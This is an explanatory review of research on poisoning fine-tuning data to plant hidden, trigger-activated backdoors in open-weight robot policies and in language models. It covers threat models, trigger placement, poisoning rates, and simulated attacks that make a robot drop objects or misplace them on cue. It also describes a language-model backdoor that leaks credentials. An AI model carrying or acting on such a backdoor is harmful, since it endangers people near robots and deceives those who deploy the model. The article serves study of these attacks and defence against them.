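# Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data and Hidden Behaviour in Open-Weight Robot Policies

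## How open robot policies are shared, fine-tuned and exposed to poisoned data

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. In robotics, those examples are recordings of robots carrying out tasks, and people now share them in large numbers. A laboratory or hobbyist can download a general-purpose control model, train it further on strangers' recordings, and publish the result for others to run on their own robot arms. Everyone who supplied recordings has some influence on how those arms move. Since 2025, security researchers have been testing how far a dishonest contributor can exploit this influence, and in particular whether a few doctored recordings can plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a cue triggers it.

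### What a robot policy learns from

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, an instruction, and the robot's joint angles and gripper position into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built on a vision-language model pretrained on images and text to connect words with what they depict. The VLA models OpenVLA, π0.5 and SmolVLA are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and train them further. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, while SmolVLA, a model for cheap hardware that Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues presented in *SmolVLA* (2025), has 450 million.

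OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step: three for how far the gripper should move, three for how it should turn, and one for whether it should be open or closed.

Developers fit such a model by behaviour cloning, which is imitation turned into an optimisation problem. A person steers the robot through a task, often by moving a second "leader" arm that the robot copies. The computer records a demonstration, or episode: the images, the instruction and the action at each step. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In the form that Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TabVLA*, give for VLA models, training minimises the loss

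L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | vₜ, x; θ) ]

Here vₜ is the camera image at step t, x is the instruction, aₜ is the recorded action, and π is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The sum runs over the steps of one demonstration, and E averages over all demonstrations. Some policies also take the joint state as input, alongside the image and instruction.

This loss has no term for whether an action was sensible. Training treats whatever the demonstrator did as correct, so a contributor who changes the recorded actions changes what the model is trained to do. The same holds for SmolVLA, which also uses the recorded actions as its target but learns them through flow matching. Training mixes the recorded actions with random noise, and the model learns, under a squared-error loss, to predict the direction that links the noise to the recording. At run time, it starts from pure noise and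 produces a movement in ten steps.

Most current policies predict an action chunk rather than a single action. A chunk is a short run of future movements that the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation. SmolVLA's chunks hold 50 actions, which at 30 actions a second is a little under two seconds of motion. In their physical tests, Shukor and colleagues let the robot finish each chunk before the cameras supplied a new image, but in simulation they made a new prediction after every action. If a robot finishes its chunks, a cue for hidden behaviour has to be in view at the moment of observation, and it then governs everything the arm does until the next observation.

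Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) rarely changes the whole model. Shukor and colleagues froze SmolVLA's vision-language part and trained only the component that generates actions, which has about 100 million parameters. Another common method is to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the full model. The adapter replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 32 wide, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. The adapter file is small enough to publish separately, and users add it to a copy of the base model.

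### From contributor to downloader

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) followed most of the route a policy usually takes. They downloaded the public SmolVLA checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from a model hub, a site where people publish and download models and datasets. They recorded 400 episodes of an arm placing a Lego brick on a black square, fine-tuned the model on 320 of them with a few poisoned ones mixed in, and ran the result on an SO-101, a 3D-printable arm whose parts cost roughly €225. Different people ordinarily control each stage, but here the two researchers played every role, so the experiment is evidence that the route works but not that a stranger has used it.

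| Stage | Who controls it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights on a hub | The developer who released them | The starting model and the data behind it |
| Demonstrations | Each contributor, for their own episodes | Images, instruction text and recorded actions |
| Fine-tuning run | Whoever does the fine-tuning | The choice of datasets, filtering, relabelling, the loss, which parameters move |
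| Published checkpoint or adapter | The account that uploads it | The weights themselves, during training or after it |
| Working robot | The downloader, and to a degree anyone nearby | Cameras, instructions, objects in view, further fine-tuning |

Contributors can enter this route earlier than the table suggests, because SmolVLA's base model was pretrained on community recordings. Shukor and colleagues used 481 datasets from the Hugging Face hub, recorded in homes as well as laboratories, with 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames in total. This pretraining raised average success on three physical tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%, which gives developers a good reason to use strangers' data.

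The team used only some of the available datasets, selecting them by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. Many instructions were useless, and some were just a placeholder or a single word such as "Up", so the team gave a small vision-language model sample frames and the original text and had it write a new description of the task. They also matched camera names by hand and dropped surplus views. Some of these steps might protect against poisoned data, though none was meant as a security measure. A suspicious word in an instruction may not survive a rewrite, and the policy cannot learn from a mark visible only in a discarded camera view. The team did not rewrite the recorded actions in any comparable way.

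A contributor who adds one average-sized dataset to the SmolVLA collection supplies about 48 episodes, or 0.2% of the total. Bühler and Schutera calculate that poisoning 1% of the collection would take about 230 episodes, or roughly five average datasets with every episode altered. They leave open whether 1% would have the same effect at that scale as in their small experiment. For fine-tuning, Shukor and colleagues used only 50 demonstrations for each physical task, so a single bad episode would make up 2% of one of those sets.

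The full pool of shared datasets is much larger than SmolVLA's selection. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, provides a common format for recording and sharing demonstrations. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in this format, according to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026). More than half came from the low-cost SO-100 and SO-101 arms, whose roughly 9,100 datasets were typically small and held about 137,000 episodes in total. The Franka Panda, a much more expensive research arm, accounted for only 588 datasets but nearly 927,000 episodes. LeRobot can also stream a dataset from the hub during training, so a developer can use it without storing a full copy or watching the demonstrations.

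Hugging Face (2026) counted 26,991 robotics datasets on its hub in 2025, up from 1,145 the year before, which made robotics the largest dataset category there. According to Yang Liang's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, the number had grown to 15 times its level of a year earlier by the company's autumn 2026 report, and robotics ranked second to text generation. The two most downloaded robotics datasets of the preceding 30 days, with over 900,000 downloads each, came from the robot maker AgiBot and from Peking University. Individuals supply a great many of the datasets, but institutions supply some of the most heavily used ones, so the number of datasets alone is a poor guide to exposure.

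Cadene and colleagues found that ACT was the most uploaded policy on the hub as of September 2025. ACT is a small model that can learn one task from as few as 50 demonstrations. Its inputs are images and joint state, with no instruction, so an attacker cannot use a word as a cue. LeRobot also supports π0 and SmolVLA, and in July 2026 NVIDIA and Hugging Face announced that they were bringing NVIDIA's open VLA model GR00T 1.7 to the library, according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA and Hugging Face bring new models and frameworks to LeRobot* (2026). Much of the security research on hidden behaviour, including Xu and colleagues', mainly tests OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, and the results may not carry over to the small policies that hobbyists train most.

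### Backdoors and how researchers score them

A backdoor is behaviour that a policy learns in training and shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be an object on the table, a mark in the image, a word in the instruction or a position of the robot's joints. Without the trigger, a backdoored policy should behave like a normal one, so a developer who tests the robot only on its intended task is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

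An attacker can plant a backdoor by supplying demonstrations that pair a trigger with the actions the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The attacker can alter existing demonstrations, which requires no robot but limits how far the poisoned data can depart from the originals, or add new ones, which allows far more freedom. Other contributors' clean episodes then help the attacker by teaching the policy to work properly whenever the trigger is absent.

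The poisoning rate is the share of training episodes that the attacker has altered or added. The highest dose in Bühler and Schutera's experiment was three poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones, a rate of just under 1%. Some studies count individual steps instead, which can give a very different figure. If an attacker alters the last fifth of three episodes in a set of 300 equally long ones, the rate is 1% by episodes and 0.2% by steps. When an abstract reports a very low percentage, it is worth checking which unit was counted.

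Success needs more than one number too. The clean success rate is how often the policy completes its proper task when no trigger is present, and an attacker wants it to stay high. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces whatever effect the study counts as success, and here definitions diverge. For *BadVLA* (2025), which tests an attacker who controls the training, the effect is task disruption, meaning that the robot stops completing its task. The formula is

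ASR = min( 1, (1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀) )

where C and T are the attacked policy's success rates without and with the trigger, and C₀ and T₀ are the same rates for an unattacked policy. On one set of long tasks the unattacked policy succeeded 96.7% of the time with or without the trigger, and the attacked policy succeeded 95.0% of the time without it and never with it. The score is 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. Dividing by T₀ is a sensible precaution, because a trigger can be a nuisance in its own right: when the trigger was a mug, its mere presence brought the unattacked policy down from 96.7% to 93.3%.

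The 98.2% would be the same if the robot froze, flailed or dropped everything. The target success rate is a much stricter measure because it counts only runs in which the triggered robot completes the whole task the attacker chose, such as putting a different object in a different place. Some studies use an intermediate measure and look for one specific wrong movement. Xu and colleagues, whose project was later named DropVLA, count an attack as successful if the gripper opens promptly after the trigger appears. This is more targeted than general disruption, but far short of making the robot complete the attacker's task. Two papers can therefore both report attack success rates near 100% for quite different results.

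Most of these figures come from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark in which a Franka Panda arm handles household objects. It was designed to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. Researchers now mostly use four suites of ten tasks: Spatial varies the arrangement of objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot must do with them, and Long (also known as LIBERO-10) combines several actions in sequence. Shukor and colleagues used a training set of 1,693 demonstrations across the 40 tasks. They ran ten trials per task, and SmolVLA completed 87.3% of them, compared with the 76.5% they list for OpenVLA. Because the tasks are shared and the simulator takes few resources to run, researchers can repeat an attack hundreds of times under controlled conditions. But the images are rendered, so a trigger that works in the simulator has not been tested with a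 real camera, changing light or a hand in the way.

### Who the attacker is

The evidence concerns three kinds of attacker, and it is easy to credit one of them with the powers of another.

A data-only attacker, like an ordinary contributor to a shared dataset, supplies some of the fine-tuning data but cannot see or change the training run or the resulting weights. The attacker does not control how many clean episodes are mixed with the poisoned ones, whether someone filters or relabels them, or which parameters fine-tuning updates.

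A training-control attacker runs or alters the training. The usual example is a company that trains models for customers who lack the hardware. The attacker in *BadVLA* can add samples, rewrite the loss and change the optimisation procedure, but can't change the model's architecture or how the customer deploys it. Such an attacker has much more power than a contributor because they can add a loss term that pushes the model's internal response to the trigger away from its response to normal images, which demonstrations cannot do directly.

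An attacker can publish weights without having a customer. They can train a model however they like, edit it afterwards and upload it under a plausible name. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes tampered LoRA adapters on open platforms in this category. A downloader sees a file of numbers and a description. Hubs scan uploads for malware, but a backdoor of this kind does not need harmful code.

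If poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor, someone who controls the training can plant it too by adding the same data, but an attack that relies on control of the training may not work through data alone. When Chen and colleagues restricted the BadVLA method to data poisoning, it produced their chosen target behaviour in just 13.1% of triggered runs on LIBERO's Spatial suite, and the policy lost most of its ability to do its normal tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, since BadVLA was designed to disrupt a task, not to reach a target. Even so, the loss of normal performance is a good reason not to quote near-perfect scores from studies where the attacker controls the training as evidence of what someone who only contributes data could do.

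Papers usually call the data-only setting black-box and the settings with access to the weights or the training white-box. These terms come from settings where companies keep their models secret, and they fit open robotics badly. Xu and colleagues describe their black-box attacker as having no access to the model's architecture, parameters or gradients, yet the model they attack is OpenVLA, which anyone can download. *BadVLA* justifies its white-box attacker on the grounds that developers release such models publicly. By the same argument, anyone who contributes data can know the base model just as well. Chen and colleagues rely on this openness in their black-box attack. Their attacker cannot inspect the victim's model, so they use a public stand-in to design the poisoned images.

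A data-only attacker in open robotics can therefore know the victim's starting model very well. They can test their poisoned data by fine-tuning their own copy before they contribute anything. During the victim's run, they can't see the other contributors' episodes, the filtering, the training settings or the resulting weights. If the victim later publishes the finished checkpoint, the attacker can try the trigger on it. "Data-only" is the better term because it describes what the attacker controls rather than what they know.

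### How a trigger reaches a working robot

A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker can present the trigger. With input-stream editing, the attacker intercepts the data on its way to the policy and alters it, for instance by drawing a small mark on certain camera frames or adding a word to the instruction. With in-scene triggering, the attacker places an object, such as a sticker or a small light, where the robot's cameras will see it, without changing the robot's software.

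Editing the input stream gives the attacker exact control over what appears, where and when, but it requires access to the victim's system. An attacker might get that access through the network, since LeRobot lets a developer run a large policy on a remote computer that receives the robot's observations and sends action chunks back. Someone who can rewrite a robot's camera feed may well be able to send it false commands too, in which case the backdoor adds little. It might still help conceal the attack, since the harmful movement would come from the approved policy and not from an outside command.

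In-scene triggering is easier for an attacker than editing the input stream, because it only requires getting an object into the camera's view, which visitors, co-workers and delivery drivers can all do. It is also less precise, because distance, angle, lighting and clutter change how the object looks to the camera. An experiment that pastes a mark onto the same pixels of every image tests input-stream editing and provides little evidence about the effect of a sticker on a real table.

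Trigger words are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues treat a word in the instruction as input-stream editing, but a person who is allowed to instruct the robot can say or type the word without intercepting anything. A trigger in the robot's joint position may not need anyone present, if the arm passes through that position during normal work.

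## Why a few poisoned demonstrations can be enough

A few poisoned demonstrations can be enough because the trigger creates a situation that never appears in the good episodes. If both kinds of episode showed the same situation with different actions, hundreds of good ones would outweigh a few bad ones. A very small model makes this easier to see.

### A policy with one extra feature

Suppose a policy controls only the gripper, with +1 for closed and −1 for open, and computes its command as

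â = w·x + b·z

Here x holds the ordinary inputs and w holds their weights, z is 1 if the trigger is in view and 0 if not, and b is the weight on the trigger. Training minimises half the squared error, ½(â − a)², where a is the recorded command. The gradient of this loss with respect to b (the slope that training follows downhill) is (â − a)·z. In every clean example z is 0, so the gradient is 0 and clean demonstrations do not change b, however many there are.

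Only the poisoned examples change b, and it stops changing when their average error reaches zero. Suppose the policy has learned from the clean data to keep the gripper closed while carrying an object, so that w·x is +1. The attacker's examples show the same moment with the trigger in view and the label −1. Training settles on b = −2, and the gripper opens whenever the trigger appears. Training reaches the same b with one poisoned example as with fifty. Without the trigger, b·z is zero, so the policy behaves normally in clean tests.

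Clean data do affect how quickly b gets there. If poisoned examples make up a share p of the data and the step size is η, each training step closes on average a fraction ηp of the remaining gap. After T steps, the fraction closed is about

1 − e^(−ηpT)

The product pT is proportional to the number of times training has met a poisoned example.

A real policy receives pixels rather than a ready-made z, so it has to build a trigger detector from weights that it also uses to find bowls and plates. Clean examples therefore produce gradients on those weights, even though the examples never contain the trigger. The backdoor in the illustration can also only add a fixed amount to a command, whereas a real one may have to steer an arm from many different positions.

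*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a more realistic case, in which clean examples also vary at random along the trigger's direction. For a linear classifier, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as 1/√p, where p is the poisoned share of the data, so cutting p by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times stronger. If the model can learn a feature that lines up with the trigger, the required strength grows only as the fourth root of 1/p, and the same cut requires a trigger about three times stronger. Small networks trained on standard image sets showed the same advantage for feature learning. A large network may therefore be easier to backdoor than a linear model suggests, though the poisoned share still matters in this theory. The analysis covers classifiers that output one label, not robots whose movements change what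 they see next.

### From percentages to episodes

A low poisoning rate can mean very few episodes. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the later version of *TabVLA*, fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 LIBERO episodes, and its lowest poisoning rate works out to one or two of them. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced five of 500 demonstrations.

| Study | Training episodes | Poisoning rate | Poisoned episodes |
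|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 432 | 0.31% | 1 or 2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 432 | 5% | about 22 |
| Bühler and Schutera | 320 clean, plus the poisoned ones | 0.31% | 1 |
| Bühler and Schutera | 320 clean, plus the poisoned ones | 0.93% | 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | roughly 290 to 500 | 5% | roughly 15 to 25 |

Chen and colleagues describe their 5% as one to three episodes per task, which sounds smaller, but a LIBERO suite has ten tasks.

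Each episode also supplies many training examples. The 432 episodes in *DropVLA* contain 52,970 frames, or about 123 each, and nearly every frame can start a training example. The trigger appears only partway through an episode, and Xu and colleagues put the share of poisoned timesteps at about half the share of poisoned episodes. Their lowest dose is therefore about 60 to 120 frames. Over 15,000 training steps, with two examples per step on each GPU, each GPU would have processed roughly 35 to 70 poisoned examples. That was enough to make the gripper open almost every time a visual trigger appeared.

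The number of frames overstates the variety, however, because neighbouring frames look much alike. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes are an extreme case. Each one repeats the opening moment of a clean episode for the full 15 seconds, with the same target joint position at every step, so three episodes contain only three distinct moments.

### How clean data interfere with a backdoor

When clean and poisoned examples train the same weights, their gradients can point in partly opposite directions. A step that improves the robot's normal work then weakens the backdoor, and vice versa. Researchers measure how closely the two gradients align with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

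Huang and colleagues measured the conflict between clean and poisoned gradients on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. When a single LoRA adapter learned from all the data, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the gradients conflicted 68% of the time and their mean cosine was −0.10. This conflict is weak, but clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1. If the gradients were equally long, the clean ones would undo about ten times as much backdoor learning as the poisoned ones achieved. Training would make net progress on the backdoor only once the poisoned gradients were about ten times longer. This is a rough estimate from the mean cosine, not something the team measured. The poisoned gradients can become that much longer than the clean ones because clean gradients shrink as the policy learns its normal tasks, while the error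 on the poisoned examples stays large. With 5% of the demonstrations poisoned and the same cosine, the poisoned gradients would need to be only about twice as long.

Interference does more damage to a long redirected task than to a single movement. To open the gripper, the policy has to change one of seven numbers briefly, and the same label fits every poisoned example. To put a different object in a different place, the arm has to approach, grasp, lift, release and leave the object standing. At each stage the policy receives new images and can revert to its normal task. If each of the five stages succeeded 90% of the time, the whole task would succeed 59% of the time; at 60% per stage, it would succeed 8% of the time.

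Huang and colleagues' stage-by-stage counts are consistent with this. They retrained two earlier whole-task attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, with 1% of the data poisoned and one shared adapter. The triggered robot nearly always approached the trigger object. But with GoBA, the proportion of runs still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing, and with BackdoorVLA it fell by 45.0 points between releasing and stable placement. More poison seems to help. In *AttackVLA* (2025), which introduced BackdoorVLA, completion of the attacker's task tended to rise as the poisoning rate increased from 2% to 10%.

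Interference is probably not the only obstacle, since five demonstrations also provide little coverage of a long task. Huang and colleagues sent clean and poisoned data to separate adapters, which requires control of the training. This alone raised completion of the attacker's task only from 68.8% to 74.6%. Optimising the trigger object's appearance, size and position made a much bigger difference.

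Chen and colleagues give interference a larger role in *ATAAT*. They argue that a sticker barely changes an image, yet fine-tuning has to attach very different actions to the versions with and without it, so the gradients conflict. In their adapted version of BadVLA, the cosine between the clean and poisoned gradients was around −0.4. A plain visual patch did even worse, leaving a policy that completed 4.5% of its normal tasks on LIBERO's Spatial suite, compared with 91.5% for an unpoisoned one. For an attacker who can only change the data, Chen and colleagues propose adding a faint pattern to the poisoned images. The pattern is computed on a public stand-in model and makes the poisoned gradients roughly perpendicular to the clean ones.

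The collapse is hard to reconcile with other results. Xu and colleagues also poisoned 5% of their episodes with a plain visual mark, and normal performance barely changed. On the Long suite, when Chen and colleagues removed the faint pattern from their own attack, the robot reached the attacker's target in only 3.2% of triggered runs but still completed 88.1% of its normal tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that the plain-patch policy's high training loss is evidence against an implementation error, but a high loss shows only that training failed, not why. Interference seems a reasonable explanation for why some backdoors never take hold, but it is doubtful that it explains why some policies stop working altogether.

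### Overlapping windows and the traces they leave

Action chunks further constrain the attacker's labels. Training cuts each episode into overlapping windows, so with chunks of eight steps a single recorded action can appear in eight windows. Suppose an attacker changes one label so that the gripper opens at step 100, and the trigger stays in view afterwards. The window starting at step 100 pairs the trigger with one "open" followed by seven "closed", while the window starting at step 101 pairs an almost identical image with eight "closed". Xu and colleagues trained with an absolute-error loss, under which the best single prediction for conflicting labels is their median, so a lone "open" among many "closed" has no effect. They therefore relabelled a continuous block of steps after the trigger appeared, so that overlapping windows agreed.

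This consistency makes the tampering easier to find. The images come from a clean run in which the gripper stayed shut, so the recorded command is "open" for several steps in a row while the following frames show a closed gripper still holding the object. The still-image episodes in the SmolVLA study are even odder, because the arm never moves towards the position its recorded actions command.

An attacker who records new demonstrations can avoid such contradictions. Huang and colleagues collected their poisoned episodes by carrying out the attacker's task in the simulator, then replayed the actions to check them. The images and actions in such episodes agree, but a reviewer could still notice that the robot did something other than the instructed task.

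### Number or share

Adding clean data dilutes poison only if the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In the one-feature policy, which one matters depends on how the developer sets the length of training. If the developer makes a fixed number of passes through the data in small batches, adding clean data also adds training steps. Each poisoned example is still used just as many times, so only the number matters. If the developer instead fixes the number of steps, training uses the poisoned examples fewer times as clean data is added, so their share matters.

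The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so larger models saw more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, and ran every configuration with three random seeds. They then tested whether the phrase made the trained models produce gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

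Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They made one pass through each dataset, so the number of steps grew with the data. Under the same condition, the effect of poisoning on the one-feature policy also depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion. They also used as many clean refusals as poisoned examples, so the data they added were ordinary instructions, which compete with the backdoor much less directly than refusals of harmful requests would.

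In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), doubling the clean data neutralised a language-model backdoor when every step used the whole dataset, but not when steps used batches of 32. The paper attributes this to the noise of small batches. The one-feature policy suggests another reason. The number of passes over the data was the same in both cases, so doubling the data doubled the number of steps only in small-batch training.

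Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it does not support 250 as a general figure. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, to make it leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. The backdoor did not install reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Clean data still had an effect, because the model often leaked credentials without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. For a different backdoor, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*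 (2026) reports a reliable threshold of 23 poisoned examples for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no more than 15 for a seven-billion-parameter model.

Harder behaviours can need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens in an attempt to make a command-line assistant run an attacker's code. That is about 240 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents, but the backdoor also had to survive later clean training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. The largest poisoned model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string, but on 92.7% when it was an ordinary-looking file path.

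For robot policies, it is still unclear whether the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned demonstrations or their share of the training data. Xu and colleagues and Bühler and Schutera each varied the number of poisoned demonstrations but kept the clean set the same, so number and share rose together. They also fixed the number of training steps, at 15,000 and 40,000 respectively, and the one-feature policy predicts that extra clean data would weaken the attack when steps are fixed. Clean robot demonstrations of the same task also show nearly the same scene as the poisoned ones, so they may compete with a backdoor more directly than unrelated text does. The distinction between number and share matters most for large shared collections. The estimate of about 230 poisoned episodes for SmolVLA's community data assumes that the share matters, but three might be enough if the number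 matters instead.

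## Simulation experiments that force a single wrong movement

Opening the gripper while it holds something is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant in a robot policy, since only one command has to change. If a few poisoned demonstrations can plant any behaviour, they should be able to plant this one. Xu and colleagues test this directly with their DropVLA attack.

### Opening the gripper on cue

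Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the robot picks up a bowl and puts it on a plate. In the poisoned episodes, at every step where the gripper was closed, they drew a small dot on the camera images, added a word to the instruction, or did both. They also changed the recorded gripper command at those steps from "closed" to "open" but left the arm's recorded movements unchanged. The poisoned episodes therefore taught the policy to carry on with the task but let go of the object.

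In the tests, the trigger appeared once the robot had lifted the object to a set height. The attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The team trained three models for each condition, with different random seeds, and ran 200 episodes with each model. An unpoisoned model shown the same triggers met this criterion in 3% to 4% of episodes, so a score in that range means the backdoor had no effect.

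The table gives the average attack success over the three models, with the standard deviation between them.

| Trigger | 5% of episodes poisoned | 1.25% | 0.31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot in the image | 99.67% ± 0.29 | 99.83% ± 0.29 | 98.67% ± 2.31 |
| Word in the instruction | 100% ± 0 | 66.67% ± 57.30 | 31.17% ± 53.12 |
| Both | 100% ± 0 | 99.67% ± 0.58 | 98.17% ± 2.75 |

The dot worked almost every time, even with just one or two poisoned episodes.

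The results for the word are harder to interpret because three similar models could not produce an average of 31% with a spread of 53 points. With 200 episodes per model, the figures fit one model at about 92.5% and two at 1% or less. At the 1.25% rate, they fit two models near 100% and one near zero. So the backdoor took hold in some training runs and not in others, rather than weakening gradually as the poison became scarcer. Pallakonda and colleagues found much the same with language models near their threshold.

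This matters for judging the risk because a contributor usually gets one training run and cannot choose its seed. An average of 31% would then mean that the contributor has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a backdoor that nearly always works, rather than a backdoor that works a third of the time. Three runs are far too few to estimate that chance precisely. For one success in three, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

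Poisoning barely reduced clean success. With the dot alone, clean success stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% at all three poisoning rates. An unpoisoned model of the same type completed 97.6% of these tasks in a separate study, *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Clean success dipped visibly only when Xu and colleagues combined both triggers at the lowest rate. It then averaged 95.5%, with a spread of six points, which suggests that one of the three models was noticeably worse.

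The gripper opened an average of 7 to 10 milliseconds after the trigger appeared. To react that quickly, the policy must have received a new image almost immediately rather than at the end of a long action chunk, so the speed reflects the test setup as well as the strength of the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the dot needed much less poison than the word because the training data vary far more in their images than in their instructions, so the policy learns to rely on the images. Another of their tests fits this explanation. When they gave only the word to a model trained with both triggers, the gripper opened in just 1% of episodes. The dot had always accompanied the word during training, so the policy could fit the data without learning the word as well. The policy was able to learn the word, since at a 5% poisoning rate the word worked every time when it was the only trigger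 used in training.

### When the trigger looks different

An attacker may not be able to reproduce the trigger exactly, so Xu and colleagues tested their already trained models with only the trigger changed. Replacing the dot with a triangle, doubling its size or making it mostly transparent had no effect. The model trained on the dot alone still opened the gripper in 99.5% of episodes. Covering part of the wrist camera's view also had no effect.

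Moving the dot to the centre of the image cut attack success to 0.5% for the first model and 31% for the model trained with both triggers. But moving it to the opposite corner, which is further away, left success at 85.5% and 100% respectively, so distance from the original position can't be the whole explanation. The dot may be harder to pick out in the centre, where the bowls and the gripper usually appear, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from others.

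The result also bears on how realistic the attack is. In *TabVLA*, the team classes its dot-only condition as in-scene triggering, but they drew the dot on the same pixels of every image, which makes it input-stream editing. A real sticker moves across the image as the arm or camera moves, and position is exactly what this backdoor was sensitive to. (The team later tried the attack on a physical Franka arm, where this problem does arise.)

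The backdoor carried over to different tasks when the trigger was visual. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the visual trigger, a dot, opened the gripper in about 96% of the episodes in which the robot reached the trigger point, while the trigger word did so in under 1%. The dot looks the same in every task, whereas the word now appeared in unfamiliar instructions. The 96% excludes episodes in which the robot never reached the trigger point, so it is not the share of all attempts in which the robot would drop something.

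### Leaving the timing to the policy

In all these tests, the trigger appeared at the moment when the gripper was supposed to open, so the policy had to learn what to do but not when to do it. A trigger phrase in the instruction is usually present throughout the task, so the policy must behave normally for most of the task and recognise when to make the wrong movement.

Liu and colleagues tested this harder version with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They trained each policy to make four different mistakes, each with its own ordinary-sounding opening phrase. The gripper could close too early, grasp to one side of the object, open too early, or release the object to one side of its destination. Their test for success was

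‖d − Δ‖₁ < γ

Here d is the gripper's position relative to the object or destination when it first closes or opens, Δ is the offset the attacker chose, and γ is a small tolerance. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean that the absolute errors along the three axes are added. Dropping the object somewhere else counts as a failed attack.

Liu and colleagues' main method requires control of the training. It pairs each normal example with a triggered one and adds a loss term that penalises the policy if the trigger phrase changes its action by more or less than the attacker intended. They also ran a comparison in which the policy simply imitated a mixture of normal and triggered demonstrations, which is much closer to what a contributor could achieve. However, when they varied the share of poisoned data in a separate test, they used shares from 10% to 90%, far more than a few bad episodes.

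These are the results on the Spatial suite, in percent:

| Policy and training | Clean success | Early close | Offset grasp | Early open | Offset release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, mixed data only | 95.4 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 0.2 | 92.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered loss | 98.8 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| π0.5, mixed data only | 90.2 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| π0.5, altered loss | 92.8 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

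Trained on mixed data alone, OpenVLA-OFT learned to grasp or release in the wrong place, but almost never to close or open too early. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how little of each poisoned episode differs from normal behaviour. In one example, the phrase was present throughout but only 23 actions had changed, so all the remaining steps trained the policy to ignore the phrase.

π0.5 had no such trouble. Liu and colleagues think that its separate action-generating component, which learns by flow matching, may be better at keeping normal and triggered behaviour apart. Whatever the reason, control of the loss added little for π0.5, and the data did most of the work. There was a cost, since an unpoisoned π0.5 completed 97.0% of the tasks and the one trained on mixed data only 90.2%. A developer with a good baseline might notice a drop of that size.

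Word triggers were unreliable in OpenVLA when very few episodes contained them, but phrases worked well in π0.5 with much more poisoned data. This weakens any general claim that words make poor triggers.

Liu and colleagues also reran DropVLA, and on the Spatial suite it opened the gripper early, as intended, in only 1.4% of runs. This low score shows that DropVLA does poorly at a task it was not designed for, and it does not contradict the near-perfect scores that Xu and colleagues report. Xu and colleagues tested whether the gripper opened promptly when the trigger appeared, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it opened at a chosen place, using a model that had to learn four mistakes at once.

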